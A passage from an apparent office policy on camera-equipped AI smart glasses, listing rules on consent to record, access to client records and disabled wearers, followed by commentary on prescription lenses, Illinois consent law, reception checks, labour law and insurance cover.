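3. Disabled staff and visitors may use the assistant for purposes agreed with the firm, such as finding a room. They may not save or stream video or use face recognition without separate approval.
4. Nobody records or transcribes a conversation unless everyone in it has agreed beforehand. Anyone may refuse without giving a reason.
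5. Client records, passwords and disciplinary meetings are off limits to any assistant that the firm has not approved.
6. Nobody wears the glasses in toilets or changing rooms, unless rule 2 or 3 applies and the camera is covered.
7. Anyone who sees the glasses in use may ask the wearer to switch them off or tell reception. Secret recording may lead to discipline or removal from the office.
8. These rules do not limit anyone's legal right to document working conditions or report wrongdoing.

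**Prescription lenses.** A rule that took effect overnight could leave some staff unable to work. The 60 days give them time to get another pair, and paying for the lenses should cost the firm far less than a dispute. The firm cannot expect a client who visits for an hour to buy new glasses, so reception should keep some opaque covers. A cover does not stop the microphone, so rule 2 also requires the wearer to switch the glasses off.

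**Disabled wearers.** Rule 5 creates a problem for a blind accountant, whose job is largely reading client records. Before the rule takes effect, the firm should have ready either a document reader that doesn't send the records to an outside company or an approved assistant whose contract bars human review of the records and training on them. Colleagues need to know that the accountant has permission to use the glasses, but they don't need to know the medical reason.

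**Meetings.** Illinois generally prohibits secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent, so the chair should ask for consent at the start and again if someone joins late. If a deaf employee needs captions and another participant objects to the glasses, the firm should look for a way to protect both the employee's access and the other person's privacy, such as a human captioner or captions that nobody stores.

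Reception can add a question about cameras and microphones to the visitor sign-in form, since staff won't recognise every model of glasses. Staff should not rely on the recording light, which may stay off during AI requests. Nobody should grab a person's glasses or search their phone. A manager can ask the wearer to delete a recording, but if it may be evidence of a crime, the firm should speak to a lawyer before anyone deletes it.

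The eighth rule protects the firm as well as its staff, because US labour law can invalidate recording bans that discourage employees from acting together over pay or safety. The firm should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers claims about recordings. Sellers reports that insurers are narrowing their cover for data gathering and generative AI, so the firm might have to pay for a privacy claim itself.
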